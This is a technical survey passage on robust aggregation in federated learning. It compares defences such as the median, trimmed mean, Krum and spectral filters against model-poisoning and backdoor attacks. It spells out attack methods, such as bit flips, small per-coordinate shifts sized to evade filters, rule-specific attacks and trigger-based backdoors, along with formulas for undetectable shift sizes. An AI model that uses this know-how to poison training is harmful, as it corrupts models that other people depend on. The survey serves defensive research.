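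Alqallaf and colleagues studied robust estimates that follow any linear change of coordinates, including stretching as well as rotation. They proved that many well-known estimates of this kind break down once the share of bad values in each column exceeds

1 − (1/2)^(1/d),

which is the share at which half the rows contain a bad value. It is 50% for one column, 13% for five, 7% for ten and about 0.7% for a hundred.

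They also ran a small test with 100 rows and 15 columns, adding a constant to 15% of the values, so more than 90% of the rows contained a bad value. As the constant grew, the errors of two standard robust estimators increased without limit, and a third estimator crashed once the constant passed 7. The coordinate-wise median hardly changed.

Alqallaf and colleagues acknowledge that the median has a matching weakness. Using the median won't detect a row whose values look normal one by one but make no sense together. As a compromise, they suggest applying vector-wise methods to small groups of columns. With 1% of values bad, a group of 10 columns is clean in 90% of rows, but a group of 69 is clean in only half. Splitting a model with a million parameters into groups of 69 would produce more than 14,000 groups.

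### Rules that survive

The proof for the coordinate-wise median relies on the median staying within the range of the correct values as long as they are the majority. Its squared error is therefore no larger than that of the worst correct value, which in turn is no larger than the sum over all n − q correct values. Adding up the columns gives an expected squared error of at most

(n − q) × dσ².

If the square root of this is smaller than ‖g‖, the average output must point in broadly the right direction.

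With 20 clients and q = 8, this condition requires the true gradient to be about 3.5 times as long as the typical noise in one client's gradient. That may hold early in training, but it fails as the model converges and g shrinks. Replacing the worst value with a sum also loosens the bound as more clients join, although in practice more clients should help.

Xie and colleagues also propose the mean around the median, which averages the n − q values nearest to the median in each column. A follow-up paper, *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), adds a rule of the same name that computes the trimmed mean of each column and then averages the n − q values nearest to it.

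Both rules drop q values per column, while the trimmed mean drops 2q. For the values 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and 9, both rules drop only the 9 and return 1, whereas the trimmed mean gave about 1.03.

The *Phocas* paper replaces the condition on angles with a plainer one: the expected squared distance between A and g must stay below a constant, Δ. If V is the total variance of an honest gradient and the server knows q, the proven values are

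trimmed mean: Δ = 2(q + 1)(n − q)/(n − 2q)² × V

Phocas: Δ = 4V + 6 × (the trimmed mean's Δ).

With 20 clients and one bad value per column, the error bound is about 0.23V for the trimmed mean and 5.4V for Phocas. With eight bad values per column, the bounds are 13.5V and 85V. Picking one honest client at random would give an error of V, which is always lower than the bound for Phocas. The theory gives no reason to prefer Phocas to the trimmed mean, and the case for it rests on experiments.

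### Flipped bits and a gambler

Both papers test 20 clients on MNIST with a network of about 118,000 parameters, and on CIFAR-10 with a larger convolutional network. They average ten runs of each experiment.

In one attack, Xie and colleagues corrupted one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates by flipping four of its bits, including the sign and the two highest bits of the exponent. A value of 0.01 became roughly −1.5 × 10¹⁷. On MNIST, this affected 0.04% of all values, but every update contained some corrupted values. The model still trained with the median and the mean around the median, and with the trimmed mean and Phocas in the follow-up paper. The mean, the geometric median, Krum and Multi-Krum failed, and changing the number of attackers that Krum and Multi-Krum assumed didn't help.

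In a second attack, called the gambler, 20 servers each hold a twentieth of the parameters. The attacker controls one server and multiplies each incoming value by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%. On MNIST, this produces about three bad values per client, and in roughly a third of rounds no update is clean. These figures ignore gradients that are exactly zero, which the multiplication leaves unchanged. Only the four coordinate-wise rules withstood the attack, and they trained almost as fast as plain averaging does without an attack.

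The mean around the median also crashed under the gambler attack when the server set q to 2, probably because three or more bad values landed in the same column. This happens only about once in seven million columns, but the attacked server handles nearly 6,000 columns in each of 500 rounds, so about one run in three would contain such a column. A single bad value of that size is enough to ruin the model. The median needs no estimate of q and avoids this risk.

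The ranking changed in another test, where the attacker controlled whole updates. Six of the 20 clients sent the negative sum of all correct gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median ended in bad solutions, while Multi-Krum came close to normal training. The mean around the median and Phocas performed as if there were no attack. With six bad values at one end of a column, the median falls at about the 30th percentile of the honest values, always on the side that slows learning. Averaging the values around the median largely corrects this.

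These tests use values so extreme that a server could catch them with a simple range check and then run Krum on what remained. They show which rules tolerate scattered bad values, but subtler corruption would be a harder and more informative test.

### Can good values repair bad ones?

The median ignores a bad value but does not estimate what it should have been. If coordinates depend on one another, the good values in the same row may contain that information.

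Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with data on 297 cars. The recorded width of the Fiat 500 Abarth is unremarkable on its own, but too small for a car with its top speed and acceleration. DetectDeviatingCells finds this error by predicting each value from the other columns and flagging values that are far from their predictions. With only two related columns, such a method may detect that a row is odd but not which value is wrong. More related columns can help identify the wrong value, so Raymaekers and Rousseeuw remark that high dimension may be something of an advantage here.

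In *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2020) work out how much this can help. They assume that r hidden factors determine all d values in a clean row through a fixed matrix. They measure redundancy by m, the smallest number of coordinates whose removal stops the rest from determining all the factors. The value of m is 1 if the coordinates are independent and d if they are all copies of a single number.

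Anyone who knows the matrix can restore any row with fewer than m missing values. If an attacker has replaced values instead of deleting them, the limit drops to m/2, because the wrong values must also be identified. For example, a majority vote among d copies of one number recovers it as long as fewer than half are false. When an attacker corrupts a fraction a of all values, redundancy lowers the best achievable error from the order of a × d to the order of a × d/m.

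Repair is much harder in practice. Liu and colleagues prove that recovering replaced values is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Their experiments on five real datasets cover only missing values, created by hiding the smallest values in each column. Filling the gaps before averaging always beat the column-wise mean and median on three datasets, and cut the error by up to half on the other two when few values were missing. Discarding every incomplete row did worse than both the column-wise mean and the median.

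Federated learning is poorly suited to such repairs. If the server doesn't know the matrix, the guarantee for learning it from incomplete data requires (r + 1)(d − r) rows, where r is the number of factors and d is the number of parameters. With ten factors and a million parameters, that is about 11 million updates, while a round supplies perhaps 20. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Hubert and colleagues cite an analysis of data with 921,600 columns, though most methods that estimate all the correlations can handle only about 20 columns.

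The server can also skip repairing the bad values, because it needs only an average of the updates. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw note that the coordinate-wise median still estimates the centre of the data reliably under this kind of corruption, although correlations are far harder to estimate.

### Who would corrupt a few values everywhere?

Xie and colleagues consider an attacker on the network who changes values between client and server. The *Phocas* paper cites a bit-flipping attack on LoRaWAN, a wireless standard for low-power devices, and notes that such attacks can work even on encrypted messages. When several servers each hold a slice of the parameters, an attacker at one server can alter that slice of every client's update. Coordinate-wise rules are also more practical in this setup because each server can compute medians on its own slice, while Krum needs the servers to exchange information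 about distances.

Digital signatures weaken this case considerably. If each client signs its update, the server can detect any change made in transit. Signatures don't catch errors that arise before the client signs or after the server checks the signature.

Faulty hardware can cause such errors through silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites evidence from commercial training of language models that permanent or marginal defects silently disturb gradients and parameters. But a few defective machines resemble a few bad clients more than bad values scattered across every client's update, and an error early in a calculation spreads to every value computed from it.

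The errors are also not always large enough for a median to exclude. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the noise they add to gradients within one training step is small compared with the true gradient. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some large deviations fade, while other errors bias later updates and do lasting damage. Operators of a data centre can also rerun a calculation, which a federated server cannot do. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao reran each step that looked suspicious, which effectively limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

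A more basic problem with the generalised model is that its extra protection usually goes unused against deliberate attacks. A malicious client normally controls its whole update, as Blanchard and colleagues assume, but cannot change anyone else's, so the other n − f updates are wholly clean.

A limit of q bad values per column describes random faults much better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker who can reach every client's update has no reason to stay within it. The gambler on MNIST corrupts about 59 values per round and scatters them at random. By placing ten of them in each of five columns, the same attacker would control half the values in those columns and could set their medians at will. Liu and colleagues model this stronger attacker, who may corrupt a fixed share of all values, wherever they lie. Once that share reaches 1/d, the attacker can replace an entire column, and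 without redundancy no rule can recover its average.

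## How do small shifts in every coordinate get past dimension-wise filters?

The median and the trimmed mean keep their output within the range of the honest values, which is enough to stop a spike. But that range is often wide compared with the step that training needs. Suppose the honest values for one parameter average −0.002 and have a standard deviation of 0.01. About 42% of honest clients then send a positive value, so an output of +0.001 is well within the honest range but still moves the parameter the wrong way.

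*A Little Is Enough* describes an attack that exploits this in every coordinate at once. The malicious clients train honestly on their own data, pool the results, and use them to estimate the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values in each coordinate. They then all send the same update, whose value in every coordinate is

μ + zσ.

The attack uses the same z for every coordinate, with values from 0.2 to 1.5 in the paper's tests. The basic attack does not depend on the direction in which training is moving each parameter, so in about half the coordinates it pushes the parameter further in that direction.

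### How large a shift is safe?

To control the median, the malicious clients need a majority of all values to be at or above theirs. With 50 clients, a majority is 26. If 24 clients are malicious, two honest clients must happen to send something even higher. In general, the number of honest clients needed is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

where the brackets mean rounding down. *A Little Is Enough* then takes the largest z for which

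Φ(z) < (n − s)/n.

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. For n = 50 and f = 24, the right-hand side is 0.96 and z is 1.75. For f = 10, the attack needs 16 honest clients, so the right-hand side falls to 0.68 and z to about 0.47.

This formula overstates the safe shift, because only the n − f honest clients can supply the s higher values. With 24 malicious clients, 26 are honest, and on average only one of them lies above 1.75σ. If the honest values are normally distributed, two or more do so in only about 28% of coordinates. The condition should therefore be

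Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f).

A conference reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* wrote it in this form, and *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) used it in tests of the attack.

| Clients | Malicious | z, counting all clients | z, counting honest clients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 51 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

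A value above the safe shift still affects the median, however. If ten malicious clients among 50 all sent a billion, the median would fall between the 25th and 26th of the 40 honest values, about 0.3σ above their average. Against the median alone, the attackers gain nothing by keeping their values small. They need to do so because they may not know which rule the server uses, and a distance-based filter would reject a billion.

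### Why the same update fools Krum

A shift of zσ in each of d coordinates has a total Euclidean length of

√(d × z²σ²) = zσ√d.

At z = 1, this equals the largest spike that a lone attacker can hide in a single coordinate. It is also the typical distance of an honest update from the average, so the malicious update is no further from the average than a typical honest one. At any smaller z, it is closer.

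Krum's limit for the spike depended only on its length, so it carries over directly. Krum selects the malicious update as long as

z < √((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)).

For 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, Krum's limit is 1.36. It never falls below 1, even for a single attacker, whereas the safe shift for the median shrinks towards zero as attackers become fewer. Krum also passes on the whole shift, because it returns one complete update. An attack designed around the median therefore does more harm to a vector-wise rule than to the median.

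The malicious deviations all point the same way, whereas honest ones point in different directions and mostly cancel when the server averages them. A filter can't detect this shared direction from the distance between two updates or from the values in one coordinate. Spectral filters can detect it because they find the direction in which the updates vary most.

### What happened in the tests

*A Little Is Enough* reports tests with 51 clients whose data came from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with about a million parameters reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. In the test of general damage, 20% of clients were malicious and shifted every coordinate by 1σ. In the backdoor test, 24% were malicious, and the trigger was a bright 5 × 5-pixel square in the image's upper left corner.

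| Rule | Fall in accuracy, 1σ shift | Backdoor success | Accuracy on normal images with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |

The falls in accuracy must be relative, since a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points. Accuracy therefore fell to about 20% with Krum, 33% with the trimmed mean and 43% with the average.

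The ranking reflects how much of the shift reaches the model. Krum passes on the full 1σ, while averaging dilutes it to 0.2σ. The trimmed-mean variant in these tests keeps the n − 2f values nearest the median in each coordinate, here about 31 of 51. The ten malicious values, at 1σ, raise the median to about 0.3σ, just close enough for them to be kept. The rule then drops almost only honest values, mostly from the low end. For normally distributed values, this raises its output by roughly 0.5σ, more than twice as much as the plain average.

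Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation. When every client shifted its values and the server simply averaged them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 28.4% at 0.5σ and 20.9% at 1σ, close to the results for the trimmed mean and Krum. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its selection step increases the malicious share of the values to be trimmed.

Averaging is still no defence, because a single client can control the result. The paper notes that the attackers could have one client send a huge update while the others send the small shift. The small shift can also succeed against averaging if the attackers make it larger. In a backdoor test on MNIST with a limit of 0.2σ, the backdoor succeeded 36.9% of the time under averaging and at least 99.9% of the time under the other rules. With a limit of 1σ and more weight on the backdoor, it succeeded every time under averaging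 too.

The backdoor version also chooses the shift differently. The attackers train a model on triggered images and penalize its distance from the honest average, measured in units of zσ for each coordinate. They then clip each coordinate to the range μ ± zσ, so it can move up to zσ in whichever direction helps the backdoor.

### Do the tests follow the formula?

Small shifts in every coordinate mostly don't get past dimension-wise filters. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, the formula in *A Little Is Enough* allows a shift of about 0.6σ, and the corrected formula allows about 0.36σ. Yet the accuracy tests used 1σ on CIFAR-10, with slightly fewer malicious clients, and 1.5σ on MNIST. *A Little Is Enough* justifies 1.5σ as a cautious choice below 1.75σ, but the 1.75σ figure comes from the example with 24 malicious clients. At 1.5σ, only about three of the 39 honest clients would send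 a higher value, and the attack needs 14 to do so.

So the malicious value was almost never the median in these tests, which therefore provide little evidence about how well the safe shift works. They do show that an attacker can do serious damage without controlling the median. But a larger shift also makes the attack easier to detect. Özfatura and colleagues found that Multi-Krum removed every malicious update at 1.5σ. In the MNIST test in *A Little Is Enough*, however, Krum selected the malicious update at 1.5σ, slightly above the theoretical limit of 1.36σ. That limit assumes that honest values vary independently, which may not be true of real updates.

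Only the main backdoor tests, with z at 0.2, stayed within both versions of the formula, so they are the best evidence for the claim in the title. In those tests, the small shift got a backdoor past all three robust rules.

The harm from a small shift also depends on the size of σ relative to the true gradient. If the honest average in a coordinate is 2σ, a shift of 0.3σ hardly matters, but if the average is 0.1σ, the same shift can reverse the step. On MNIST, where clients' updates vary less, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 82.4% when all clients shifted by 1σ. One reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* called it close to a tautology that defences fail outside their working assumptions, and wanted more analysis of when honest updates vary too much. Another thought three models on small datasets were too few. The published paper's abstract makes the attack conditional on high enough variance between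 clients.

### Attacks designed for one rule

An attacker who knows the server's rule can do better than adding the same shift to every parameter. In the attack described in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), the attacker predicts whether each parameter would rise or fall in this round without an attack, then tries to push it as far as possible the other way. The method for doing this depends on the server's rule.

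Against Krum, the attackers need the server to select one of their updates. They move every parameter of the current model by the same amount λ, against the direction in which it is predicted to change. The other malicious clients send near-copies, which give the first update close neighbours and improve its Krum score. To find λ, the attackers start from a proven upper limit, run Krum themselves and halve λ until Krum picks their update. If they can't see the honest updates, they run this test on clean updates computed on their own clients.

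Attackers of the trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately and need no search. If a parameter is about to fall, all malicious clients send values above the largest honest one, and if it is about to rise, they send values below the smallest. The server trims these values, but it also trims as many honest values from the other end, which shifts the result. With 20 malicious clients among 100 and normally distributed honest values, the trimmed mean shifts by about 0.42σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values. Fang and colleagues prove that, for an attacker who can see the honest values, no other choice pushes the parameters further in one round. Attackers who can't see them estimate the mean and σ from their own clients and send values 3σ to 4σ from that mean. The same attack works on the median.

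The main tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. For neural networks and attackers who saw only their own clients' data, the error rates rose as follows:

| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11% → 75% | 6% → 14% | 6% → 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16% → 90% | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue samples) | 29% → 73% | 17% → 69% | 17% → 57% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 3% → 17% | 2% → 14% | 3% → 17% |

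Krum had the highest error on the three image datasets. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because Krum adopts one client's model, whereas the other two rules combine values from many. But all three rules did badly on tissue samples, so combining many clients' values does not reliably protect the model.

The attacks transfer unevenly between aggregation rules. In a simpler model trained on MNIST, the attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error unchanged at 14%. It shifts every coordinate by 3σ or more, far beyond the roughly 1.28σ that Krum accepts in this setup. The attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 14% to 70%, but the trimmed mean's only from 12% to 15% and the median's from 13% to 18%. A server could therefore benefit from keeping its rule secret, at least against these attacks.

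Fang and colleagues also tried removing, before aggregation, the updates that most increased the model's loss on 100 held-out examples. This brought the trimmed mean's error down from 23% to 12%, its level without the attack. Under the attack designed for Krum, Krum's error fell only from 72% to 58%. The test also requires the server to have trustworthy data, which dimension-wise and vector-wise filtering normally don't need.

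### Does secrecy help?

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) showed that hiding the rule protects the server much less than those transfer results suggest. The attackers average honest updates, choose one direction for the whole vector, such as the opposite of that average, and look for the largest step in that direction that serves their purpose. If they know the rule, it determines how large that step can be.

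When the attackers don't know the aggregation rule, they keep the malicious update close to the honest ones. One version, Min-Max, requires the malicious update to be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. If honest updates vary independently, with the same standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates, this limit allows a shift with a total length of about σ√d, or an average of 1σ per coordinate. *A Little Is Enough* used the same size of shift on CIFAR-10, but the Min-Max attackers choose a more harmful direction.

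On CIFAR-10, with AlexNet and attackers who could not see honest updates, the attack for a known rule reduced accuracy by 45.6% and the attack for an unknown rule by 44.5%. Fang's attack reduced it by 11.8% and *A Little Is Enough* by 30.0%. Knowing the rule made almost no difference here compared with the choice of attack. The low figure for Fang's attack doesn't contradict the proof for the trimmed mean, which assumes that the attacker can see the honest values. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also note that Fang's attack works well on the artificially uneven data that its inventors used but poorly on evenly distributed data.

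More recent attacks require the attacker to know less. *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) argues that earlier attacks were weak because malicious updates were consistent with one another only within a round. Its attackers keep their updates consistent across rounds as well, and they need no information about honest clients.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, also remove the communication between malicious clients. They point out that controlling 20% of a million clients means coordinating 200,000 devices, which requires something like a botnet and risks detection. In their attack, malware on each device computes an honest update and adds a predefined perturbation, scaled using the sequence of shared models the server has sent out. The attack got past eight defences on six datasets and did more damage than six earlier attacks. The attacker still has to infect a large number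 of devices, even though they don't need to be coordinated.

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Trapsetter attack, designed to challenge a server that switches between several aggregation rules. The attack steers the model to a nearby set of parameters where it performs badly, and increases the damage by a further 5 to 15% compared with other recent attacks.

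*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) examines clients that add random noise to their updates to protect their data. This noise increases σ, and therefore how far an attacker can shift each coordinate without being filtered out. Attacks on Multi-Krum became effective once 10 to 15% of clients were malicious, and the threshold was similar for the trimmed mean. In one case, accuracy under the trimmed mean was below 55% even without an attack, which left little accuracy for an attack to reduce.

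Fang and colleagues had found about the same threshold without privacy noise. That threshold is far above the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for large systems. When they made 1% of clients malicious, attacks on robust rules reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings, because an attacker with that share can move the median by only about 0.013σ and the trimmed mean by about 0.027σ. In a federation of ten hospitals with one malicious member, the attacker can move them by about 0.14σ and 0.19σ, which is close to the 0.2σ shift that reduced the accuracy of plain averaging by 28% on CIFAR-10.

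### Outvoting the signs

When clients send only a plus or minus sign for each coordinate, an attacker doesn't have to disguise the size of its changes. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, prove that the most obvious attack, sending the opposite of the true gradient's sign in every coordinate, is also the strongest. Earlier theory had covered only attackers who could not coordinate.

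Suppose that an honest client gets the sign of a coordinate right with probability p and that a share a of the clients is malicious. The correct votes then make up (1 − a)p of the total on average. They form a majority if

a < 1 − 1/(2p).

If honest clients are always right, the vote tolerates anything below one half. But p depends on how large the true gradient is compared with the noise. For normally distributed noise, the limits are:

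| True gradient in the coordinate | Honest clients with the right sign | Malicious share tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 98% | 49% |
| 1σ | 84% | 41% |
| 0.5σ | 69% | 28% |
| 0.1σ | 54% | 7% |

With many clients, this is the same condition as the corrected formula for the safe shift. The majority sign is the sign of the median, so the attackers win the vote in a coordinate exactly when they could have pushed the median past zero. Sign voting therefore prevents large steps but is as vulnerable to small shifts as the median. It also gives every coordinate a step of equal size, including those where the attackers win the vote.

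As the model converges, the gradient shrinks and p approaches one half, so the vote is weakest towards the end of training. To offset this, the convergence proof by Mengoli and colleagues requires large batches. Each client must use as many examples per round as there are training rounds, so a run of 1,000 rounds needs 1,000 examples per client in every round.

### Can momentum expose the shift?

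A shift of 0.3σ is hard to detect in one round, but the malicious clients repeat it. Over 100 rounds it adds up to 30σ, while the random errors in the average of 40 honest clients' updates add up to only about 1.6σ. A server that keeps no record of earlier rounds cannot notice that the same clients are always on the high side.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for every rule that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds, there is a training problem on which attackers cause a lasting error proportional to the malicious share and σ², however long training continues. The proof covers the median and the trimmed mean as well as Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median.

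The remedy they propose is momentum on the clients' side. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

new average = (1 − β) × current gradient + β × previous average.

Random errors from different rounds largely cancel in this average, while a repeated shift does not. If the gradient stays about the same and the errors are independent, β = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation between honest clients to about 23% of σ, and β = 0.99 reduces it to about 7%. At β = 0.9, a shift of 1σ is more than four of these smaller standard deviations, which is easy to detect. To avoid detection, the attackers must shrink the shift by the same factor. Momentum thus helps both families of rules without changing the filter.

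Clients need to apply the momentum before the server filters their updates. If the server applies it to the combined update instead, the updates being filtered still contain the original noise, and the shift is already in the result. *A Little Is Enough* also used a momentum of 0.9 in its tests, without specifying where it was applied, and the attack still worked.

Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a new rule called centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result, limits how far each client's update may lie from it, and averages the clipped updates. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, using only the aggregation rule and momentum as defences. The attacks included *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation, in which malicious clients send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number, here −0.1. Momentum generally improved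 all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum nearly matched training without an attack.

The paper is inconsistent about the strength of the first of these attacks. Its main text gives five malicious clients, but an appendix gives eleven and a shift of 1.06σ, the safe shift for eleven. The formal guarantee for centred clipping is very loose. It covers at most 10% malicious clients and includes a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce.

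Momentum has three further limits in federated learning. It needs the same clients to take part round after round, but a phone among millions may rarely be selected more than once. The proof also assumes that the malicious clients stay the same. If the attacker can control different clients each round, Karimireddy and colleagues show that their negative result applies to every method, with or without memory. Finally, momentum cancels only random errors. If clients hold different kinds of data, their updates differ in the same way every round, so momentum doesn't remove this part of σ and attackers can still hide in it.

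Attackers can also use the history. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigns the small-shift attack to get past centred clipping. The server broadcasts its momentum, so the attackers know roughly the point around which it will clip the next updates. Yue and colleagues describe the method, called relocated orthogonal perturbation, as taking this known direction and adding a component at right angles to it, which avoids opposing it openly. A median of clients' momentum has no such public reference point to exploit, but it still lets through a shift within the honest clients' spread, although momentum makes that spread smaller.

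## How does the possible damage grow with the number of parameters?

With or without momentum, a small shift reaches every coordinate at once, and the errors add up. Suppose that a tenth of the clients in a large federation are malicious and all send values above the honest ones. If honest values are normally distributed, this moves the median by 0.14σ in each coordinate, about as much as one attacker among ten hospitals could, so no single parameter suffers much. Over d coordinates, however, the total error has a length of

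√(d × (0.14σ)²) = 0.14σ√d,

or 140σ for a model with a million parameters.

Under the same attack, the trimmed mean is off by 0.21σ per coordinate, or 213σ in total. Judging whole updates isn't enough to avoid the problem, because the geometric median's error, given by f/(n − f) × σ√d, also grows with the number of parameters d and comes to 111σ here.

In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues give the general rule for methods that treat coordinates separately. If a share ε of the updates is malicious, an error of about εσ in each of the d coordinates becomes an overall error of about εσ√d.

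Within one coordinate, no rule can improve on the median here. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives two normal distributions with different averages, and malicious values for each that make the two mixtures identical. A server that sees only the mixture can't tell which average is right. For ε = 0.1, the averages can be 0.28σ apart, so every rule is off by at least 0.14σ in one of the two cases.

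The limit depends on how the honest values are distributed. Suppose a tenth of all clients send 1.78σ, and the rest are split evenly between −σ and σ. The tenth could be attackers or an honest minority with unusual data, and the honest average is 0 in the first case and about 0.18σ in the second. In general, if a fraction ε of clients are attackers, they can force an error, up to constant factors, of εσ if honest values are normal, ε^(3/4)σ if their fourth moments are bounded, and √ε σ if only their variance is bounded.

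None of these limits has to grow with d. Lai and colleagues note that a rule with enough data and unlimited computing time could keep the total error near εσ in any number of dimensions. The factor √d comes from filtering each dimension separately, and it is the main theoretical argument for looking at whole vectors.

### What a single direction reveals

If malicious clients add 1σ to every coordinate, as in some tests of *A Little Is Enough*, they all shift their updates in the same direction. The shift has length σ√d for d parameters, or 1,000σ for a million. When coordinates vary independently, honest updates have a standard deviation of only σ along that direction, the same as in a single coordinate. A median taken along that direction would therefore limit the error there to 0.14σ.

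The server doesn't know u, but the attack leaves a trace in the variance. If all malicious updates lie at a distance Δ from the honest average, they move the overall mean by b = εΔ and increase the variance along their direction by

ε(1 − ε)Δ² = (1 − ε)b²/ε.

For ε = 0.1, moving the mean by only 1σ adds 9σ² to a variance that would otherwise be about σ². Spectral filtering looks for a direction with too much variance and removes the updates responsible for it:

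1. The server computes the mean of the updates and their covariance matrix, a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together.
2. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most (the matrix's top eigenvector) and the variance in that direction (the largest eigenvalue).
3. If this variance is below a threshold, the server stops and returns the mean.
4. Otherwise, it scores each update by how far its component in that direction lies from the mean.
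5. It removes the updates with the highest scores and starts again.

When the process stops at step 3, no direction has variance above the threshold. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) reports thresholds of about 4.5 to 9 times the honest variance. With a threshold of nine times, attackers who still make up a tenth of the updates can shift the mean by at most 0.95σ in total, regardless of the number of parameters.

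Versions of the filter differ mainly in step 5. Diakonikolas and colleagues look for a cut-off beyond which more updates lie than a normal distribution would allow, and remove everything past it. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised version that removes each update with a probability proportional to its score and always removes the furthest one. Both versions remove some honest updates, which does little harm as long as dropping a few of them hardly changes their mean. The server has to search for the top direction again after each removal because malicious clients may have split up among several perpendicular directions.

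Lai and colleagues found another method in the same year, and their explanation of it shows why the top direction alone can mislead. Attackers can place a few updates far from the average on opposite sides, so that they cancel out in the mean but create very large variance. The other malicious updates then shift the mean in a perpendicular direction, where the shift is less noticeable.

One algorithm first reduces the weight of updates far from the coordinate-wise median, which limits the total variance that attackers can add. They can't add enough to inflate the variance in half of all directions, so the server takes the ordinary mean in the half of the space with the least variance and repeats the procedure in the other half. About 20 halvings reduce a million dimensions to one, where the server takes the median. The error grows with √(log d), which is about 3.7 for a million parameters,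 while √d is 1,000.

### Too few clients for the guarantee

Lai and colleagues ran their code on 5,000 samples with 500 dimensions, or ten samples per dimension, which took a couple of seconds on a laptop. A round of federated learning may have far fewer samples than dimensions, such as 50 updates with a million coordinates each.

For normally distributed data with known covariance, the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires on the order of d/ε² samples. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million updates, even before logarithmic factors. Much of this requirement has nothing to do with attackers. The mean of 45 honest updates is itself off by about

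σ√(d/45) = 149σ,

slightly more than the 140σ that attackers can add to the median.

The attackers' contribution is still more serious because a repeated shift accumulates faster than random errors. Over 100 rounds, the random errors add up to about 1,490σ, while a constant bias of 140σ adds up to 14,000σ.

Having few clients also makes the filter less sensitive. In a million dimensions, 45 independent honest updates are almost perpendicular to one another once the server has subtracted their average. Each lies about 1,000σ from the average in its own direction, where the others have components close to zero, so every honest client looks like an outlier in some direction. In a round of 50 clients, the measured variance in such a direction is about dσ²/50, or 20,000σ². A server with a threshold of 9σ² would keep deleting honest clients, so the threshold has to be far higher.

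Attackers can avoid detection by staying below it. Suppose that the other five clients know the honest average and all send it with zσ added to every coordinate. The variance along their common direction is about 0.09z²dσ², which exceeds the honest figure of 0.02dσ² only if z is above 0.47. A shift just below 0.47σ per coordinate moves the mean by 47σ. This is a third of the median's error, which is a useful improvement but far smaller than the factor of 1,000 that the theory seemed to imply. A lone attacker among ten hospitals can shift each coordinate by up to about 1.05σ without standing out, which moves the mean by 105σ.

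These figures assume that a million coordinates vary independently, which is the worst case for the filter. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that honest clients' combined updates stay close to a small number of directions over many rounds. If honest updates varied equally in only 100 directions, each direction would have a hundredth of the total variance. The theoretical advantage over the median would shrink from a factor of about 1,000 to about 10, but a server would need far fewer clients to obtain it.

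### Spectral filters in federated learning

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a spectral filter called DnC ("divide and conquer") in the same paper as their Min-Max attack. The server picks a random subset of coordinates, subtracts the mean from the updates on that subset and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then discards the clients with the largest squared components in that direction, and the number it discards is proportional to the expected number of attackers. The server can repeat this with other subsets, and it averages the complete updates of the clients that were never discarded.

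DnC needs an estimate of f instead of a variance threshold, and it samples a random subset of coordinates to keep the calculation small. Any subset will include part of a shift made in every coordinate but will usually miss a spike in just one. If the server samples 10,000 of a million coordinates, it has a 1% chance of including the spike. DnC is therefore better suited to small shifts across all coordinates than to the attack that El Mhamdi and colleagues used against Krum.

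Tripathi and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the main directions in which honest updates vary can also imitate this variation by confining malicious updates to those directions. Their defence estimates the directions from the combined updates of earlier rounds, runs Krum on the components along them, and then rejects updates whose components in other directions are too large.

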